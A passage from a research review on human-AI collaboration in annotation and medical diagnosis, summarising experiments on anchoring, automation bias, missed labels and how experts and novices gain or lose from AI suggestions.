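One possible remedy for anchoring is to show the suggestion only after people have given their own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 crowdworkers, who picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the design. The researchers combined the results for these three designs, which did not differ significantly.

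| | Unaided | Suggestion at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, since people working without the AI still did much better on the items it got wrong. The designs also did not raise overall accuracy. On the three quarters of items the AI got right, people's accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent. By a rough calculation, that loss cancelled most of the large gain on the remaining quarter. People also tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them avoid the AI's mistakes.

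*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. In the experiment, 130 people were given two well-known brain teasers that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People working alone got 33 percent right, people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49 percent, and people who answered alone before they could consult it got 67 percent. Those who answered first consulted ChatGPT about twice as often, and its answers were always right in this experiment, which may explain much of their success. If its answers had been wrong, consulting it more could have made them do worse.

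Making a first judgment does not stop people from moving towards the AI's answer, either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts gave percentage estimates both independently and after seeing the AI's advice. On average, their final estimates were about halfway between their independent ones and the AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not doing so made their own better. Other specialists may be better at resisting suggestions, as may fact-checkers, who can look up evidence.

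The surest benefit of asking for a judgment first is a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. Researchers can use it to measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers and to score a model against labels it did not influence. But people must do the whole task unaided before they review anything, so the suggestions no longer save time. A project could limit the extra work by asking for a first judgment on only a random sample of items.

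Some projects already collect human labels before comparing them with a model's. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo first judged for themselves what short sentences reveal about a speaker, such as whether the person is a parent. A senior expert later reviewed some of the cases where a model disagreed, and changed the annotator's label only if there was clear evidence against it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much anchoring this prevented. Before annotation began, a language model had also helped the team refine the guidelines, which could have influenced the labels.

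### Showing two conflicting answers

Another approach is to have reviewers choose between two conflicting outputs instead of accepting or rejecting one suggestion. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses this method to label historical documents. Because the outputs conflict, reviewers can't simply approve what is on the screen.

Results from Berzak and colleagues support concentrating on labels where programs disagree. They looked at labels that a reviewer had approved but that differed from the from-scratch version. Judges preferred the from-scratch version in 74 to 85 percent of cases when only one of the two programs had proposed the approved label, and in 52 to 58 percent when both had. Most of the harm from anchoring therefore came from labels on which the programs disagreed, and showing both answers would have alerted the reviewer to those disagreements.

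Showing reviewers only the labels on which two models disagree works less well when the models make the same mistakes, because reviewers never see those mistakes. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other about the New York themes more than either agreed with people working without AI. If both models had applied "Basing decisions on data" too broadly, reviewers could not have corrected the shared errors.

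## Specialists annotating clinical notes and other expert texts

The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot. Specialists know their subjects better, and those who annotated medical, educational and political texts rejected or changed many of an AI's suggestions, but they were worse at noticing what the AI had left out. Suggestions usually saved them time, but the evidence that their labels improved is weaker.

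### Wrong suggestions in clinical notes

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues studied 18 clinicians who annotated hospital notes for about eight hours each. All had completed at least two years of medical school, but 14 were still students.

Clinical notes are full of shorthand. "Carbo" may stand for the chemotherapy drug carboplatin, and "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. The clinicians had to mark every passage that named a medical concept and then choose its label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000.

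In the first part of the study, some clinicians saw a list of ten possible labels whenever they marked a passage. The list cut the median time to choose a label from six seconds to three. To test whether clinicians relied on the list too much, the researchers removed the right label from some of the lists. Where the software was naturally weak, these clinicians searched the vocabulary themselves 82 percent of the time. Where the researchers had removed a label the software would normally have offered, they searched 73 percent of the time. They labelled 53 percent of those items correctly, compared with 76 percent for the other clinicians. They had apparently learned where the software tended to fail, which left them less prepared when it failed elsewhere.

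In the second part, most of the clinicians received pre-annotations. The program that produced them was crude by today's standards, because it proposed a label only when the text exactly matched a term in the vocabulary. It covered about three-quarters of the passages that needed a label. For one group, the researchers also added pre-annotations to passages that needed none. The table shows how the clinicians responded, and most of the figures are medians.

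| The program's output | Clinicians with pre-annotations | Clinicians without |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage, right label | Accepted over 99% | Labelled 86% correctly |
| Right passage, wrong label | Left 17% unchanged | – |
| Passage that needed no label | Kept 33% | – |
| Nothing, although a label was needed | Marked 58% | Marked 74% |

Clinicians kept nearly all of the correct labels and changed most of the wrong ones. The errors they accepted often looked like snap judgements. For a patient with a persistent cough, the program proposed "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it, although they could open the definition with one click.

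More skilled clinicians did not seem less likely to accept wrong labels. One accepted 58 percent of them despite above-average accuracy in the first part of the study, while another accepted only 8 percent but had found fewer labels than average. Flagging low-confidence labels made no noticeable difference, and neither did the highlights shown to translators and programmers in other studies.

### Labels the AI had missed

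Levy and colleagues write that the clinicians took "less initiative" when they had pre-annotations, meaning that they added fewer labels where the program had proposed none. Clinicians with pre-annotations marked 58 percent of the passages the program had missed, compared with 74 percent for clinicians without them.

That comparison is weak because only three clinicians worked without pre-annotations. Comparing clinicians with their own earlier work gives better evidence. Between the two parts of the study, the scores of clinicians who received pre-annotations fell by an average of 12 percentage points on passages of this kind, while the others' scores rose by 4. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.01). This is a test of interaction, which the business-text study lacked.

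The loss was largest for phrases of several words. Everyone working without pre-annotations marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart's right ventricle, but only 46 percent of those with pre-annotations did. The program may have already marked only the word "thrombus", making the phrase look finished.

The clinicians did not notice the change in their work. In the exit survey, they all said that pre-annotations had made the remaining passages easier to label. One clinician, who reported double-checking for unmarked passages, had fallen from 63 percent to 37 percent.

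Even so, people with pre-annotations found slightly more labels overall. A rough calculation from the medians shows how. The program covered 76 percent of the passages, and people kept nearly all of the ones it had marked correctly:

passages found without pre-annotations = 0.76 × 0.89 + 0.24 × 0.74 = 0.85

passages found with pre-annotations = 0.76 × 0.99 + 0.24 × 0.58 = 0.89

The higher total would help a hospital that wants to count its patients with diabetes, but it might not help a developer who wants to train a better model. A new model has the most to learn from passages that the program missed, which make up about 21 percent of the passages found in the first case and 16 percent in the second. Levy and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which each model learns from labels that repeat the previous model's omissions.

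### How much people overlook in any case

People also miss a lot when they annotate unaided. In the Duolingo project, Gao and colleagues found that routine human labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of nine speaker attributes, but recall was often around 0.5. For example, the annotators missed that an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. These figures seem to come from sentences chosen largely because a model and the annotators disagreed, so recall on the whole collection was probably higher.

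An AI's draft can reduce omissions even if the people checking it search less. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared people extracting data themselves with people checking data extracted by a version of the language model Claude, for six reviews of medical research. Recall was 86.5 percent for people alone and 89.4 percent with the AI. Missing items were the most common error with both methods.

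In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (Goel, Gueta and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked drug names, doses and similar details in hospital discharge summaries. The suggestions came from PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, which the researchers had set up to favour recall, as in the more successful version of the face-marking AI. The experts were the three who had done best in a trial among seven medically trained annotators. The results below are for 93 documents.

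| | Recall | Precision | Minutes per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.847 | 0.762 | – |
| Experts starting from scratch | 0.908 | 0.893 | 16.2 |
| Experts reviewing the AI's labels | 0.914 | 0.885 | 12.0 |

Experts who reviewed the AI's labels missed no more than experts who worked without them, and took 26 percent less time. They still overlooked much of what the AI had missed. Across all 216 test documents, review raised recall from 0.850 to 0.921, a net 47 percent of the possible gain.

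When the same experts reviewed drafts by human colleagues, recall rose from 0.789 to 0.912, or 58 percent of the possible gain. Reviewers evidently overlook gaps in human drafts too. The lower figure for the AI's drafts may mean that the experts trusted them more, or that the AI missed details that were harder to find. Some of the apparent omissions were probably labels with the wrong boundaries, which are easier to notice than missing labels.

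### Reasoning in medical and school cases

In the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, experts annotated short German texts in which university students explained how they had diagnosed a fictional patient or the cause of a fictional pupil's behaviour. They marked where the student gathered evidence, evaluated it, proposed a hypothesis or drew a conclusion. These steps can begin and end anywhere in a sentence, and even experienced annotators agreed only moderately about them.

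Three of the five medical annotators and two of the four school annotators received suggestions from a small neural network of a kind that large language models have largely replaced. Its F1 was 0.63 on medical texts and 0.55 on school texts. The experts accepted 56 percent of its suggestions on medical texts and 54 percent on school texts, and many of the suggestions they rejected were wrong only in their boundaries.

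All the annotators had worked on similar texts before the experiment. Compared with that earlier work, medical annotators spent 35 percent less time per text if they received suggestions and 21 percent less if they never did. For school texts, the reductions were 20 percent with suggestions and 11 percent without. Practice thus explains more than half of the apparent saving. The rest is uncertain because individual results varied widely, from 7 to 54 percent faster with suggestions and from 8 percent slower to 36 percent faster without.

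To measure consistency, the researchers repeated 50 texts in a later batch without telling the experts. Experts with suggestions matched their own earlier labels about as well as the control group did. On the medical texts, their average agreement with themselves was 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the control group. On the school texts, both averages were about 0.71.

The suggestions influenced the experts who saw them, who agreed with the neural network more than the controls did, by about 0.1 on the alpha scale. But they also agreed with the controls about as well as the controls agreed with each other, so Schulz and colleagues call the bias negligible. The effect was much smaller than in the New York experiment, where crowdworkers adopted most of GPT-4's themes. The experts had each labelled about 250 texts before they saw a suggestion, so they already had settled views. They also had instructions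 to accept only what they would have marked anyway.

It is unknown whether the labels became more accurate, because the gold standard came from majority votes and meetings among the same annotators. On medical texts, the three who saw suggestions could outvote the two who did not.

The researchers also tried personalised models, each trained on one expert's earlier labels. Such a model might save more time by suggesting what that expert would have marked. But each was trained on only 250 texts, compared with at least 550 for the shared models. The personalised suggestions were less accurate, and the experts accepted fewer of them.

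Agreement among the school annotators who received suggestions fell from 0.80 to 0.72 when they switched to personalised models. Schulz and colleagues think the models led the annotators to label differently from one another. But agreement in the control group also fell in the same round, from 0.73 to 0.67, so the texts may simply have been harder.

### Drug side effects in patient notes

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used a more recent AI in a randomized experiment from October 2026, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. In the experiment, 17 research staff looked for six such side effects, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart. For each one, the staff recorded how severe it was, whether the doctor blamed the drug and how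 certain the doctor seemed, separately for current and past episodes.

The AI was "agentic" in that it split the work among several specialised steps, all of which used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It ran the steps for detecting and grading side effects three times, and a further step settled any differences. The staff saw the AI's labels already filled in, with the supporting passages highlighted in the note.

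Each person annotated ten notes with the AI and ten without, in random order. Specialists had labelled the notes by hand in an earlier phase of the project, so the gold standard did not come from editing the AI's output.

| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds |
| All six current severity grades correct | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Single current severity grades correct | 76.3% | 80.9% |
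| Current drug attributions correct | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Agreement on current severity, first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current severity, second set of notes | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The scores for all six grades look very low because a single wrong grade makes the whole note count as wrong. If each grade independently had a 76.3 percent chance of being right, all six would be right about 20 percent of the time (0.763⁶).

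The AI's help raised the number of fully correct annotations from 33 to 44 out of 170, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The improvement in individual severity grades was not significant. The evidence is stronger for attribution, where the AI only had to find what the doctor had written about the cause.

Agreement rose far more than accuracy. With the AI, people gave nearly identical grades, yet about three-quarters of their annotations contained at least one wrong grade, so they must often have made the same mistake. Gallifant and colleagues think reviewers probably anchored on the AI's labels, and say that their study can't separate useful consistency from complacency. In an earlier test, the AI had an F1 of 0.92 for detecting current side effects but only 0.66 for grading them, so reviewers had many grades to correct. The rates at which they kept or changed the AI's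 grades would show how often they did.

The time saving is large, but the AI may not account for all of it. Unaided staff entered their labels in a spreadsheet, while the AI's suggestions came in a purpose-built application with keyboard shortcuts. A third condition with the same application but no suggestions would show how much time the application itself saved.

### Whether the research staff were experts

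Sixteen of the 17 participants were clinical research coordinators, and one was a research nurse. Coordinators help run clinical trials, and many extract data from patient records. Grading a side effect also takes clinical judgement. For example, if a patient with an underactive thyroid is in hospital, the grade depends on whether the thyroid problem caused or prolonged the stay.

The coordinators had one hour of training in the scheme, and their unaided agreement of 0.22 and 0.51 suggests that many had not mastered it. In another phase of the project, an oncologist and a trained research assistant reached a kappa of 0.88 on severity. That phase used different notes and a different measure of agreement, but the gap is wide. The coordinators were experienced at reading medical records but nearly new to this kind of grading, so their gain in accuracy may not carry over to oncologists.

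### Details of terrorist attacks in the news

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, studied annotators for the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks. The annotators all had at least a master's degree and a background in studying political violence. Their job is to group news reports about the same attack and then record nine details about it, such as the place, the weapon and the number of people killed.

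The AI could not do the grouping alone. The best method, based on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, exactly reproduced 203 of the experts' 371 groups. One difficulty was that a single news digest often describes several attacks.

The AI was more useful as an assistant in the second step, where annotators adopted 60 percent of the details it proposed and worked 25 percent faster. Adoption ranged from 40 percent for the exact location to 92 percent for the country. Annotators do not seem to have accepted the suggestions blindly, because experts who had not seen the AI's answers gave the same ones about 55 percent of the time. The two percentages come from different measures, so they are only roughly comparable. In the New York experiment, by contrast, suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's themes that a majority chose.

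Specialist knowledge helped annotators correct some of the AI's errors. For example, the database's rules count an assassination with a bomb as an assassination, but the AI had not been given the rules and tended to label it a bombing. A trained annotator can correct this quickly.

Other visible errors were as hard to check as omissions. When the articles did not contain a detail, most of the language models that Gu and colleagues tested recognised this only about a quarter of the time and otherwise supplied an answer. To reject an invented casualty figure, an annotator has to read every article about the attack and confirm that none gives a figure. Specialists therefore correct visible errors most reliably when the evidence against a suggestion is easy to find.

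Annotators who saw the AI's details agreed with each other more, but Gu and colleagues do not show that these annotators were more accurate. The clear gain was that annotation took less time.

### Time or quality

Specialists often have little room to improve in accuracy. In the small randomized trial *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, participants made no errors with or without AI, so it could only improve their speed. They averaged 27.5 minutes with it and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025) were about equally accurate with and without AI but significantly faster with it. They saved the least time on facts that usually appear in a paper's abstract and much more on trial results, which they would otherwise have to find in the main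 text.

Suggestions save less time when many are wrong. In the study by Levy and colleagues, a correct pre-annotation cut the median time to choose a label from seven seconds to five, but a wrong label added about five seconds compared with starting from scratch. With 62 correct pre-annotations and 14 wrong labels for every 100 passages, the net saving would be 62 × 2 − 14 × 5 = 54 seconds, or about half a second per passage.

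In a larger randomized trial, AI assistance made reviewers modestly more accurate but no faster. *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency of eligibility criteria prescreening* (Parikh, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance for reviewing patients' records to see who might qualify for a cancer trial. Accuracy improved most for criteria such as biomarkers and cancer stage. The average review took 37.4 minutes with the AI and 37.8 without. Perhaps the reviewers still read the whole record and used the AI's answers as a second opinion, which would help them catch details they had overlooked without reducing how much they read. The paper also reports that automation bias, a tendency to defer to the machine, limited performance on some criteria.

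How people use the suggestions may determine whether they gain time or quality. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the clinicians who saved the most time tended to make more errors. Some accepted pre-annotations in less than a second and only then looked through the remaining text. One of the clinicians who accepted the fewest wrong labels took almost twice the median time.

Levy and colleagues propose splitting the work between two people so that annotators still look for labels the AI missed. One person would annotate the text without suggestions, and another would then add anything that only the AI had found. Pre-annotations would not distract the first annotator from unmarked text, but the project would lose most of the time that suggestions save.

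## Reading medical scans at different levels of experience

Few annotation studies include enough experts and novices to compare how much each group gains from AI, but studies of medical images often do. A doctor who calls a mole a melanoma is labeling it, much as an annotator would. However, doctors train for years before they read scans alone, and a wrong diagnosis can mean needless surgery or an untreated cancer, whereas other annotators can outvote a wrong label in a dataset. In many of the medical studies, less experienced readers gained more from AI on average, but wrong AI suggestions also tended to mislead them most.

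### The gap without AI

In *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* (2025), Multusch, Hansen and colleagues had 15 people outline structures on 53 chest X-rays of intensive care patients with pneumonia. Five were medical students, five radiology residents and five radiologists with more than five years of experience. The researchers compared each outline with one that three senior radiologists had agreed on, and scored the match with the Dice coefficient, which is F1 applied to areas.

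Experience mattered most where edges were hard to see. On the cloudy patches that pneumonia leaves in the lungs, students averaged 0.516 out of 1 and senior radiologists 0.631. The groups differed much less on the heart and lungs. Even the seniors fell 0.37 short of a perfect score on the patches, over three times the gap between them and the students. Years of experience also predicted individual scores poorly, since the reader with by far the most experience was only average on most structures.

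*Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* (Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested AI help with this kind of outlining. A radiologist and a medical student marked internal bleeding on CT scans of 57 injured patients. Another radiologist graded the outlines from 1 to 9 without knowing their origin.

| Source of the outline | Median time | Average grade |
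|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 788 seconds | 6.3 |
| Radiologist alone | 602 seconds | 7.8 |
| Radiologist editing the student's outline | 193 seconds (editing only) | 7.7 |
| AI alone | – | 7.8 |
| Radiologist editing the AI's outline | 69 seconds | 8.4 |

The radiologist and the AI together did better than either alone, although for bleeding in the pelvis the AI's outlines already had an average grade of 8.5, and editing did not raise it. The student never edited the AI's outlines, so it is unclear whether a novice could have edited them as well as the radiologist did.

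### Skin lesions and the claim that novices gain most

The usual source for this claim is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), which tested 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists, dermatology residents and general practitioners. Participants sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first unaided and then with AI. When the AI gave a probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent. Accuracy did not improve when the AI gave only the probability of cancer or showed similar images with known diagnoses.

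The individual scores don't match the claim in the paper's abstract that AI support raised accuracy above that of physicians or AI alone. Each batch contained equal numbers of the seven diagnoses, and the AI's average accuracy across the seven was 77.7 percent. But when the researchers pooled many people's answers with the AI's probabilities, accuracy reached 81.0 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for the AI alone.

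People with less than a year's experience changed 26 percent of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's, while those with more than ten years changed 15 percent. The experts gained only when they had been unsure, which the researchers judged by how long they took to answer. But experience was a weak predictor of benefit overall. Its correlation with the gain was −0.18, so it accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in gains. The most experienced group also had only 15 members.

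In a follow-up with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues swapped the AI's probabilities wherever it had favoured the right diagnosis, so that a random wrong one ranked highest. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5 points with the genuine probabilities and a loss of 6.3 points with the altered ones. They report that the faulty AI misled people at every level of experience.

### Chest X-rays and a statistical trap

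Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found no such link with experience. They analysed how 140 radiologists read X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI. For each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100. Their error was the difference between this probability and the gold standard's.

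The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools predicted who would benefit. Unaided skill did not reliably predict it either, and radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

The larger gains that weaker readers first appeared to make were an artifact of regression to the mean. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI helps neither. On the unaided cases, one has bad luck and an average error of 12, while the other has good luck and an average error of 8. With AI, both average 10, so the first appears to have improved by two points and the second to have worsened by two.

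If researchers identify weak readers by their unaided scores and calculate gains from the same scores, those readers will tend to appear to benefit most, even if they don't. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring unaided skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, and the link between skill and gain was no longer significant. Tschandl and colleagues avoided it by grouping people by years of experience.

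The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, whereas the skin study included participants ranging from beginners to specialists. Yu and colleagues could also easily have missed a link as weak as the one in the skin study. With the 136 radiologists who reported their experience, they had only about a 56 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.18.

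The AI's accuracy mattered more than the radiologist's background. When the AI's probability estimate was within 20 percentage points of the correct value, radiologists' errors fell by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their errors rose by 17 points.

### Wrong suggestions at different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Eleven of the radiologists were inexperienced, eleven moderately experienced and five very experienced. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen which ones would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

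Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with 20 radiology residents. Instead of looking at images, the residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. For every case, half of the residents saw a suitable estimate and half saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating and the residents recommended the right next step.

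| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The least and most experienced radiologists were less than 3 points apart when the AI was right and 26 points apart when it was wrong. Among the residents, the gap grew from 13 points to 44. A test with only correct suggestions could therefore make novices look almost as good as experts without showing how they would handle an incorrect one.

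Neither experiment had an unaided condition, so the low scores do not measure over-reliance directly. In the mammogram study, the cases with wrong ratings may have been harder. Case difficulty can't explain the residents' results, because every case appeared with both a right and a wrong estimate.

Even the very experienced radiologists rated most mammograms wrongly when the AI was wrong, while the advanced residents were hardly affected by its errors. A written description already states what is on the scan, which may make a bad estimate easier to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the mammogram figures do not apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing the AI's confidence, teaching readers how it reasons and making them feel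 accountable. The experiment tested none of these, and confidence displays have had mixed results elsewhere.

### How novices can gain more and also be harmed more

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, measured both the benefit and the harm of AI assistance in the same people. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that the AI raised at least one false alarm on half of them.

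The table gives sensitivity, the medical name for recall, and specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the reader correctly cleared.

| Readers (three in each group) | Sensitivity: unaided | Sensitivity: with AI | Specificity: unaided | Specificity: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
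| Very experienced | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With AI, the inexperienced readers missed no aneurysms. Their specificity fell, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.20). There is stronger evidence that the AI's false alarms changed their judgement. In 30 readings of the falsely flagged spots, they were certain that there was no aneurysm 19 times without AI, but only 7 times with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with AI, compared with 9 times without it. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

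False alarms matter more in practice because aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2 percent of people have an aneurysm, and that an AI flags 91.2 percent of those people and clears 83.5 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 162 without one. One in ten flagged people would have an aneurysm (the paper gives one in nine, apparently from dividing 18 by 162 instead of by 180). If inexperienced readers behaved as they did in the experiment, the AI's flags would lead them to find about six more aneurysms and raise about 24 more false alarms. The experiment did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm.

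The next table uses invented numbers to show how an average can hide this kind of harm. It lists correct diagnoses out of 100 scans, with an AI that is right on 90.

| | AI right (90 scans) | AI wrong (10 scans) | All 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, unaided | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Novice, with AI | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Expert, unaided | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Expert, with AI | 86 | 5 | 91 |

With AI suggestions, the novice makes 28 more correct diagnoses and the expert 11 more, which cuts the gap between them from 20 to 3. But on the ten scans where the AI is wrong, the novice loses half of the diagnoses they would have got right, while the expert loses one in six. The novice gains more from correct suggestions but has less knowledge to help them reject wrong ones. The value of the suggestions also depends on which diagnoses change. If the two lost diagnoses are melanomas and most of those gained are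 harmless moles, patients may not be better off despite the higher average.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly support the view that less experienced readers gain more, but with clear exceptions. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without AI. AI raised accuracy by 17 percent for the least competent group, 12 percent for the middle group and 6 percent for the most competent. With AI, the clinicians' average accuracy was 0.80, almost the same as the AI's 0.81 alone, and the weaker clinicians had started further below that level.

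In skin cancer screening too, AI can help clinicians find more disease but cause more false alarms. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6 to 92.5 percent but lowered their specificity by 6.3 percent. Expert dermatologists' sensitivity rose only from 84.2 to 86.3 percent, with no loss of specificity.

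For broken bones, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) concludes that AI usually narrows the gap between novices and experts but doesn't close it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), which pooled results from many studies, likewise found that juniors with AI did worse than seniors with AI. That difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan.

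Senior clinicians sometimes gain more from AI than juniors do. In *Interpretable two-stage deep learning for pediatric obstructive sleep apnea diagnosis* (2026), eight dentists used X-rays to diagnose a sleep disorder in children. AI raised accuracy by 16.5 points for the four juniors and 23.7 for the four seniors. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03, calculated from the individual gains listed in the paper), but with only four dentists in each, it may not hold for others. Senior neuroradiologists also gained slightly more than juniors in *Malignant cerebral edema after endovascular thrombectomy* (2026), but the margins of error were wide.

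In other studies, AI either helped radiologists without changing the differences between more and less experienced ones, or did not significantly help either group. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026) found that AI made radiologists faster and more sensitive at detecting liver tumours, but seniors still classified the tumours more accurately than juniors. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), which pooled studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant benefit for either group.

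These results are hard to combine, partly because researchers define "junior" differently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026) reports that AI assistance raised sensitivity in finding lung nodules by 17.4 points for juniors and 11 for seniors. The figure for seniors comes from a single study, and the paper warns against concluding that juniors benefit more.

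Some trials also leave out the cases in which novices are most at risk, those where the AI is wrong. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency physicians 20 chest X-rays, some with air trapped around a lung. When physicians had missed a subtle case, an AI alert led them to order a CT scan 62 percent of the time, and physicians at every level of seniority responded to the alerts. Every AI output in the study was correct, so it could not measure harm from wrong ones.

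### AI as a tool and as a tutor

An AI can serve as a tool that raises a person's score while they use it, or as a tutor that improves what they can do without it. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both uses with 336 medical students who had never diagnosed scans. After a lecture on lung disease, the students attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases and then judged whether growths on 30 lung scans were cancerous. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI during the workshop, while judging the 30 scans, at both stages or at neither. Tissue samples or three years of follow-up had established the right answers.

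| AI available | Accuracy | Precision compared with no AI | Recall compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | – | – |
| In the workshop only | 71% | +5 points | −5 points |
| While judging scans only | 75% | +15 points | −9 points |
| Both | 81% | +16 points | +5 points |

Students who had AI while judging scans raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more cancers unless they had also learned with it. Those who had learned with it showed only a borderline gain in recall over students with no AI.

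Learning with the AI made students more willing to accept its correct answers. Their keep rate was 84 percent, compared with 77 for those who met the AI only while judging scans. They corrected about as many of its errors, 65 percent compared with 67. The AI was right on 83.3 percent of the scans, so the accounting identity gives

AI while judging only: 0.833 × 0.77 + 0.167 × 0.67 = 0.75

AI in both: 0.833 × 0.84 + 0.167 × 0.65 = 0.81

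Both groups would have scored slightly higher by accepting every AI answer. Still, they corrected far more of the AI's errors than the inexperienced mammogram readers did. One reason may be that this was a yes-or-no question, so anyone who rejected a wrong AI answer was right. On the mammogram scale, a reader could reject the AI's wrong rating and still choose another wrong one.

In a second experiment, 240 other students all judged the last 15 scans without AI. Those who had never had AI scored 78 percent, those who had used it in the workshop scored 82 percent, and those who had used it on the first 15 scans scored 88 percent. Using the AI as a tool had therefore also taught students something, perhaps because they had to examine each scan and decide whether they agreed.

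The AI also made students' mistakes less alike. In the first experiment, when a student without AI misread a scan, an average of 47 of the 83 others in the group misread it too. If errors had fallen on scans at random, about 27 would have. When students had AI while judging scans, the average was 26, close to the 21 expected by chance. A majority vote of three students was right 70 percent of the time without AI and 83 percent with it. The AI seems to have corrected errors that students shared after the same brief teaching, and students seem to have rejected enough of its mistakes to avoid just copying them.

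He and colleagues estimate that experienced radiologists score between 78 and 93 percent on comparable scans, so the students who had AI throughout came close to that level. But no radiologists took the same test, with or without AI, and the researchers did not follow the students long enough to learn whether the improvement lasted.

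## Checking facts in AI-written answers

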